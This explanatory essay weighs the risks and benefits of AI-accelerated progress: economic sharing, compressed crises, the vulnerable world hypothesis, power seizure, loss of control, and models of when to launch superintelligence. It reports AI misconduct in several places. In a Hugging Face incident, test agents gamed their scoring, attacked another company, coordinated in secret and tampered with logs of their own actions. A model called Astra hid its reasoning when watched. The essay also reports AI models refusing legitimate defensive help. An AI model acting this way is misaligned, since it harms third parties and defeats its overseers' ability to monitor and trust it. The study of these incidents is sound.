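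Unemployment is a poor guide to who receives the gains. In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, it reaches only 4.6 per cent, well below recession levels, but owners' income rises by 19 per cent and workers' total pay by 1.4 per cent. Anthropic recommends that governments also watch wages and the labour share. Giving those measures the same weight as unemployment would help governments detect a boom that leaves most people in work but mainly benefits owners.

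It is also doubtful whether sharing that depends on the goodwill of AI companies would last. Hertz (2026) argues that people with concentrated wealth seldom share it voluntarily, so promises of high incomes for all may not be kept if they take effect only after the fortunes are secure. The New Republic adds that only governments can enact a basic income, even if the industry supports it. A company can also change its leaders or its policy, and a competitor that shares nothing has more money to invest.

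Some researchers are therefore looking for ways to preserve the public's power to insist on a share. Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, runs a lab that studies how AI could strengthen democracy. In Stanford GSB's *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, Hall says the aim is to help people oversee AI more effectively instead of being displaced by it. Epoch AI discusses the more direct method of giving everyone some capital and a switch that turns it off. People could then withdraw their machines from production, as workers on strike withdraw their labour. The switches would have to be in place, and hard for governments or companies to override, before workers lost the power to strike.

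## Assessing the dangers of compressed progress

Faster science can do harm through what researchers discover or through how quickly the discoveries arrive. A method for making a deadly virus is dangerous at any pace, and slower research would only postpone its discovery. If a government has days instead of years to respond to a new weapon, the danger comes from the pace itself. Most cases involve both, but slowing down helps far more when pace is the problem.

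### The twentieth century at ten times the speed

In the sped-up replay of 1925 to 2025 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, people reach the moon in mid-1929, but wars and crises also speed up. The Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb begins in October 1926, and the United States drops one on Hiroshima about three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis, the 1962 standoff over Soviet missiles in Cuba, lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would probably have been very different and much riskier.

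The harm comes from technology speeding up while people still need as much time to sleep, read and argue. If everything sped up equally, including human thought, history would follow the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the mismatch by imagining the century at its normal pace, but with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions have fixed timetables as well. At ten times the usual pace, a president's four-year term would span forty years of technological change, and a regulation that took three years to write would apply to technology thirty years ahead of what its drafters had studied.

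The missile crisis is an imperfect example, because the Soviet leaders would have been thinking at human speed too. A dispute between two governments need not shrink to 31 hours unless machines make the decisions, but the time between crises would shrink. In the replay, the world comes close to nuclear war more than once a year on average, which leaves little time to learn from one scare before the next.

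### New weapons and the balance between attack and defence

A new weapon is most dangerous when attacking with it costs much less than defending against it. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite drone swarms, which are currently much cheaper to build than to stop. A large aircraft hangar could hold one insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth. Engineered viruses could spread faster than natural ones and resist treatment, and better tools would let less skilled people make them. A much larger industrial base could also build much larger nuclear arsenals.

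*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) explains why attackers often have the advantage. A virus multiplies while researchers look for a cure, and a hacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. If a country has 1,000 important computer systems and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that at least one fails is 63 per cent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that AI that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. It also cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

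Even a purely defensive invention can lead to a war. A country with a perfect missile shield could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation, so its rivals might attack before the shield was ready. Rapid progress increases this danger, because if research moved ten times faster, a one-year lead would equal ten years of technological progress at the old pace.

Estimates of the danger vary widely. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) uses forecasts from a tournament in which superforecasters and subject specialists debated such risks. The median superforecaster gave a 4 per cent chance that, by 2100, an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years. The median specialist gave about 10 per cent. Clancy calculates that the specialists' forecasts of the yearly risk of extinction were 140 times as high as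 the superforecasters'. Neither group's figure is a firm basis for policy, because the two still disagreed by this much after long discussion.

### Weak links that slow the benefits and speed up the harm

An economy can also have a single point of failure. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones argues that the weak links delaying the large gains from AI may also bring the harm sooner, because breaking one link can be enough to cause it. His slides use the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. An AI that was superhuman only at software could still help somebody hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

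The weak-link formula for the economy, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, shows how lopsided this is. Suppose output depends on ten equally important tasks. Making one infinitely productive raises total output by 11 per cent, while cutting one to a tenth of its usual output lowers the total by 47 per cent. People would limit the loss by moving to the damaged task, but that takes time.

A summary of Jones and Tonetti's work by Princeton (2026) suggests that weak links could delay explosive growth by 75 years, which might give humanity time to deal with inequality and the risks from AI. But software is one of the first fields that AI is speeding up, so attacks on computer systems could become much more dangerous decades before explosive growth begins.

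### The vulnerable world argument

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. An atomic bomb, for example, requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If it had required only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, governments could not have kept the secret for long or removed the materials, and a few people would have destroyed cities.

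The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law.
- The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require all countries to cooperate.
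- People's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

Besides an easily made weapon, a black ball could be a military technology that rewards whoever strikes first, a profitable activity whose small harms add up to a disaster, or an experiment with a hidden flaw. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

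Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The argument does not depend on the speed of progress. If each year's worth of normal progress carried a 0.1 per cent chance of a black ball, a century's worth would carry about a 9.5 per cent chance, whether it took a hundred years or ten. Faster progress is still more dangerous, because it leaves less time to build the policing and international cooperation that might allow civilisation to survive such an invention.

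Bostrom opposes stopping all research because he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He prefers to delay the most dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, so that defences arrive first where possible. However, constant surveillance might be the only general protection against weapons that anyone could make. Bostrom imagines AI monitoring everyone through cameras and microphones in a device they wear. This would cost about $140 a person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. Whoever ran such a system could also use it to crush any opposition.

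### Seizure of power by whoever controls the AI

Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. AI systems that obeyed one person could replace them and remove that check. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways this could happen. An elected leader could use an automated army to stay in office, or insiders could hide instructions in the AI that controls the army. A company with the most advanced technology might build its own military force. Any of these could happen much faster than the gradual loss of influence that workers might suffer.

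Rapid growth would also turn a small lead into a large one. If two countries follow the same path six months apart, the leader's economy is 1 per cent larger when output grows 2 per cent a year, 41 per cent larger when output doubles every year, and four times as large when output doubles every three months. The follower might then have little chance of resisting the leader.

An automated army would require far better robots than exist in 2026. Surveillance and administration mostly require software, so a government could automate them sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the danger from people using AI to arrive before the danger from AI acting alone, because a president or company head already has much of the power needed.

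### How people could lose control of AI

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers intended. Developers now look for bad behaviour and train the system to avoid it. This fails if people can no longer understand what the system is doing, or if the system behaves well only during training and tests. A misaligned system might copy itself to other computers and disable the means of shutting it down before anyone noticed the misalignment.

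In *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI*, Amodei thinks AI models are unpredictable enough for misalignment to be a real risk. He rejects the argument that training will inevitably produce AI that seeks power, because it assumes that a model pursues a single goal relentlessly, whereas real models pick up a wide range of humanlike traits from human writing. Speed adds to the risk of misalignment. He compares powerful AI to a country of 50 million geniuses that can take ten actions for every one of ours.

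### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what it believed was an isolated environment, and some test problems may have been impossible to solve. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the agents turned a file-sharing system into a message board, reached the internet and divided up the work. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

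The agents could already produce answers to the test by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so they could make the answers look legitimate. They also tampered with records of their own actions.

OpenAI took about a week to find out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the breach on the 16th. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until the 19th. Hundreds of agents had begun using the way into Hugging Face within hours of one agent finding it. This is uneven acceleration on a small scale, because the agents' work far outpaced human oversight of it.

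Restrictions meant to hinder attackers also made it harder for Hugging Face, the victim, to get help from AI. According to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026), leading American models could not distinguish defenders from attackers and refused to analyse the data. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model instead.

OpenAI's loss of control over its agents was partial. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI failed to direct or constrain its agents for days, but it could stop them once it knew. In an interview for *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the analyst Brian Jackson adds that the agents were pursuing a task that people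 had set, had not chosen their own goals and could not sustain themselves. They were also running without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public products.

The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents can cooperate, hide what they are doing and escape a developer's monitoring, but much weaker evidence that they would try to take over. Still, these agents attacked another company over a test score, so an AI system does not need grand ambitions to do great damage.

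In July the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun called the affair mainly a public-relations story that made OpenAI's technology look powerful, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*. That view became harder to defend in August, when the outside investigators published findings from about 1,300 records of the agents' work, though OpenAI had limited them to a single week. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or worrying behaviour in September.

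People who accept the facts still disagree about the cause. Many AI safety researchers blame a failure of alignment, which they expect to get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) looks for a middle ground between these researchers and cybersecurity specialists. Better isolation and monitoring might well have prevented this break-in without changing the agents' aims. No one knows whether these measures would work against much more capable agents.

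### Lasting choices made in haste

Societies usually learn to govern a technology by making mistakes and correcting them. In a decade of compressed progress, they might have to make decisions before they had time to learn, and some of those decisions could last. The main treaty on outer space, for example, has hardly changed in nearly 60 years. If a country or company could soon mine asteroids or send machines to other stars, rules agreed in a hurry might determine who owned most of the resources within reach.

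AI could also make decisions harder to reverse. A regime's human supporters change their minds, retire and die, but an AI system could preserve the founders' values exactly and pass them on to every copy. Two countries could have AI enforce a treaty so strictly that neither could leave it, even if both came to regret it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about the rights of AI systems. Giving them no protection could be a terrible wrong if they can suffer, but giving every copy a vote would hand power to whichever system copied itself fastest.

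The claim that a bad decision could be permanent is the most speculative part of this argument. It requires AI that follows fixed values indefinitely, and developers cannot yet make AI reliably follow their intentions even during a test. A bad decision could still do harm for decades without being permanent.

### The case that speed makes the world safer

Slow progress also has dangers. In the tournament that Clancy uses, the median superforecaster gave a 3.6 per cent chance that, by 2100, a natural pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period, almost as high as the 4 per cent for an engineered one. Faster biological research could bring vaccines and treatments for both. Societies also tend to spend more on safety as they get richer; for example, the share of research devoted to health has risen.

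This leads to an argument for what Clancy calls "racing to safety". If a dangerous period is unavoidable, faster progress may shorten it by bringing forward the defences that end it. AI could also help people make better decisions, for instance by forecasting a policy's effects or finding terms that two rivals would accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the reduction lasted a couple of months.

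A simple example shows when racing to safety would work. Suppose a new danger appears once a decade, inventing a defence takes ten years of research, and installing it takes another three. Each danger then lasts 13 years, and ten dangers add up to 130 years of exposure over a century. If science goes ten times faster, the ten dangers appear within a decade. Inventing each defence takes one year, but installing it still takes three, so each danger lasts four years and total exposure falls to 40 years.

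That assumes that governments can install many defences at once. If they can install only one at a time, the first danger lasts four years, the second six and the tenth 22. The total is again 130 years, so the benefit of faster research is lost, and for much of the time the world faces several dangers at once. In this example, faster research makes people safer only if institutions can install more defences at once.

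Some dangers may have no good defence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) doubts that protective technology can work in every field where it would have to, and points out that threats of retaliation do not deter suicide terrorists. But some protections against disease are already within reach, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, ultraviolet light that disinfects indoor air, and systems to detect new pathogens. More research would improve them, but somebody still has to pay for them and put them in place.

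### Which problems can wait for later AI

A more ambitious version of the hopeful case is that developers need to solve only alignment, because superintelligent AI can then deal with every other problem, and nothing else matters if alignment fails. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, searching for drug candidates by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it far better. But they argue that other problems arise before AI can solve them, or have to be dealt with before an opportunity disappears.

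| Problem | Can it wait for aligned superintelligence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably arrive late in the period of rapid progress |
| Seizure of power | No | Less capable AI may be enough, and the winners would control what comes later |
| New biological weapons | No | They may arrive first, and defences take time to install |
| Ownership of resources in space | Only if countries agree to delay the race for them | New treaties could set the rules for decades |
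| Sharing power between rival countries | No | Agreement is easier while nobody knows who will lead |

The last row depends on uncertainty about who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything, because the first fifth would be worth far more to them than the last. Once one of them has clearly won, it no longer has this reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that an early agreement to share would be very hard to make binding, so it might not hold when it was most needed.

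Acting early can also mean acting in ignorance and making bad rules permanent. Postponing a decision can reduce that risk. Countries could agree, for example, to send no settlement missions beyond the solar system for a fixed period, and use the time to get better advice from AI.

Advice helps only if decision-makers can get it and are willing to follow it. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that British and American officials who handled sensitive work could not easily use the best models. Politicians often choose advisers for their loyalty, and might choose an AI that agrees with them for the same reason. Hugging Face, by contrast, wanted help in July that the leading American models refused to give.

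## Deciding how fast to go and what to prepare

Delaying powerful AI by a year would mean more deaths and lower incomes, but it might make a disaster less likely. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI could prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would result in 62 million avoidable deaths. Human extinction would mean about 8.2 billion deaths. By a simple count of deaths, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points.

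Treatments take time to test and deliver, so AI would not prevent every death in its first year. If it prevented one death in ten, a reduction of 0.076 points would be enough.

The delay would also cost income. If AI raised growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, a one-year delay would leave people about 7 per cent poorer in each later year of the boom. At the 5 per cent growth that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected from rapid progress, the loss would be about 3 per cent. Comparing lost income with a risk of death requires a common unit.

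### The risk worth taking for faster growth

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, uses the wellbeing (utility) that people get from consumption, and sets the utility of being dead at zero. In the simplest version, society uses AI for T years. Consumption grows at a rate g, and each year carries a risk δ of human extinction. Society chooses T to make this as large as possible:

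chance of survival × utility of consumption = e^(−δT) · u(c₀ · e^(gT))

Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

δ · v < g

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at $40,000, so v is about 6. In exchange for 10 per cent growth, Americans should therefore accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 10/6, or about 1.7 per cent.

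As people get richer, v rises and they have more to lose. How fast v rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. If wellbeing is 6 today, even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7.

If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 per cent and utility is logarithmic, society should use AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold with a total extinction risk of 33 per cent. If γ is 2 instead, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen 57 per cent and the total risk is 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, society should never start in either case. Jones chose both yearly risks only as illustrations.

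A second version replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Humanity either dies out at once or enjoys faster growth for ever. The case of γ = 2 is simple enough to work through. Wellbeing at any moment is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption compared with today. Jones adds this up over all future years, with a discount of 1 per cent a year plus the death rate m. The total is

7 / (0.01 + m) − 1 / (0.01 + m + g)

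Without AI, growth is 2 per cent and the death rate is 1 per cent, which gives a total of 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. With AI and 10 per cent growth, the total is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival multiplied by 341.7 exceeds 325, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 per cent.

If AI also halves the death rate, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200. The total becomes 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458, and the acceptable risk rises to 29 per cent. Longer life can therefore justify a much larger risk than extra consumption can.

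| Value of γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and doubled life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Most forecasters expect far less than a doubling of life expectancy. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected that rapid AI progress would make American lives in 2100 only 12 per cent longer than slow progress would. If lives became 12 per cent longer immediately, the acceptable risk with γ at 2 would be about 10 per cent.

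Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out safety research, which might make it better to wait. It also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than the table allows.

### When to launch, for people now alive

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life as long as

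(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

But people do not have to choose between launching now and never launching. Roughly, it pays to wait as long as

yearly fall in the risk ÷ chance of surviving a launch > yearly chance of dying anyway

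People with an average of 40 years left to live have a yearly chance of dying of 2.5 per cent. If the risk of extinction starts at 50 per cent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting raises the chance of survival from 50 to 55 per cent. That is a relative gain of 10 per cent, so waiting is worthwhile. After 9.4 years the risk is down to about 19 per cent. Another year would remove only 1.9 points, and the relative gain in survival would roughly equal the chance of dying while waiting. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best wait is only eight months.

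Small changes in the assumptions can completely change the best time to launch superintelligence. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent of its current level each year, the best choice is to launch at once. If people also discount the future by 3 per cent a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best choice is again to launch at once.

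Bostrom suggests developing the technology quickly and pausing briefly before deploying it, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". During the pause, researchers could test the actual system instead of guessing what it will be like. Bostrom assumes this would cut the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months and 25 per cent for the next year. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best pause lasts between zero and 1.3 years in all eight scenarios he tries.

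This plan requires developers to keep a dangerous system contained during the pause. OpenAI failed to contain the agents that broke into Hugging Face. If much of the danger comes before deployment, reaching the pause quickly is less attractive.

People also have conflicting interests. The old and the sick may not live through a long delay, and Bostrom and Jones both conclude that poor people have more reason than rich people to take risks for a better life. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country gains most from waiting.

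### Counting future generations

Bostrom's calculation leaves out people who have not been born. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom writes that he would not endorse this viewpoint all things considered. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, reply that extinction would also prevent every later life. Suppose a trillion people would live in the future if humanity survived. A year's delay that led to 62 million deaths would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.006 percentage points.

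Jones's model complicates this reply. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, discounting the future very little lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does not lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because huge numbers of future people would also live longer.

But the model compares using AI now with never using it. If society could adopt the same technology ten years later and more safely, nearly all those future people would still benefit. Longtermists therefore have good reason to wait as long as waiting reduces the risk and does not create other dangers.

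### How faster growth could lower the total risk

Jones's model assumes no risk of extinction in a world without AI. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) points out that stagnation is not safe if dangerous technology already exists. A stagnant world with a constant 0.1 per cent yearly risk of destroying itself would have a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a thousand years.

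In Clancy's "racing to safety" argument, faster progress brings both protective technology and the wealth to pay for safety sooner. Risk might then rise at first and fall later.

If the world has to get through a century's worth of dangerous progress at a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent, the total risk is about 18 per cent. If progress goes twice as fast and the yearly risk stays the same, the total falls to about 9.5 per cent. If the yearly risk also doubles, the total returns to about 18 per cent, and if it more than doubles, going faster increases the total risk.

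The 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper makes the argument for "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which all technologies speed up together. AI is instead speeding up software and cyberattacks first, so the argument supports faster progress in general more strongly than it supports faster development of the most capable AI.

The claim about wealth also assumes that societies choose their level of safety sensibly. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. A summary of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* adds that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model treated consumption as the source of risk, when new technology is the more likely source. Later versions of the model treat technology as the source, but the problem of rivalry between countries remains.

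### Anthropic's delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls on developers to slow the improvement of AI models. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling dangerous ones. But he now believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside each company. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors.

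Anthropic unilaterally postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

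In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, or about two months later with a 60-to-90-day wait.

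In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how long the wait would delay superintelligence. The delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. It is about a third of the shortest delay that Amodei hopes for.

These estimates measure how much later dangerous AI would arrive, but the delay could also make the AI safer. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from capabilities to safety and alignment work and fixed over 18,000 internal security flaws. A delay of two and a half days would lead to at most about 425,000 additional deaths, even if AI could end all deaths as soon as it arrived. Counting deaths alone, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.005 percentage points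 would offset them.

Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original training date and only Anthropic will decide when its safety work is good enough. The company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. That makes the delay more likely to be real, since false statements to investors carry legal risk, but it does not show that the extra time made the model safer.

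### Comparing the choices

Slowing the most capable AI is only one way to use the time before it arrives.

| Choice | What it could achieve | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the most capable AI | More time for safety research | Rivals or secret projects catch up, or safety tests become no more reliable |
| Speed up defensive and medical research first | Protection against new threats, and fewer deaths while people wait | Defences remain unused, or attackers benefit more from the research |
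| Remove delays in clinical trials | Earlier treatments without more capable AI | More approved drugs turn out to be harmful, or patients wait as long as before |
| Build institutions early | The ability to slow down or respond when necessary | Developers ignore warnings, or governments set limits and do not enforce them |

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and staff to its rivals. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve safety, then released the model, Astra, although testers could not tell whether it was safe. Astra recognised that it was being tested about half the time, and it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading that reasoning. Developers will have wasted the time gained by a slowdown if these problems are still unsolved when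 it ends.

Lifland thinks safety requires a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore an international agreement. Under the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", the United States and China would pause frontier research together for a couple of years. Semafor's *View* notes that existing models could still drive years of economic growth during the pause, but compares the plan to a fairy tale because it depends on leaders setting aside their rivalry. People would lose less from such a pause if existing AI could deliver more of the promised medicine and growth.

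Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, and AI could then leap ahead dangerously once it ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent.

Faster medical research would make slowing AI development less harmful. Bostrom calculates that if ordinary medicine were about to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent, waiting 50 years for safer AI would carry less risk of death than waiting 10 years does now. Defensive research also makes waiting safer, but only if people install the defences it produces. Governments could track how many hospitals, laboratories and power companies use a new defence, and how soon after its invention they adopt it.

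Removing a year of unnecessary delay from clinical trials would bring each new drug to patients a year sooner, just as discovering it a year earlier would. This would help even if AI progress slowed. But regulators might cut the testing along with the paperwork. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case, compared with 26 per cent for a trial that gives it to 300. It is therefore safer to save time by speeding up approval and recruitment than by testing the drug on fewer patients, unless doctors keep watching for side effects after approval.

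Institutions take longest to build, so it makes sense to start building them before anyone knows whether they will be needed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of governments to that of Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international tools for slowing automated AI research. Their letter, which appears in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

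In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the harm, but they warn that their preferred way of slowing down will be impossible without preparation. They want governments to decide in advance which levels of automation would be too dangerous. A company that passed one of these levels would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

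They also recommend measures that would be useful even if the dangers turned out to be small, such as more technical expertise in government and better ways for rival countries to check each other's compliance with an agreement. A rehearsal would show whether such a system worked. Inspectors could report that a fictional model had passed the danger level, and governments could time how long they took to reach a decision and confirm that the company had obeyed. If that took longer than the 60 to 90 day waiting period Amodei proposes, the period would end before anyone had acted.
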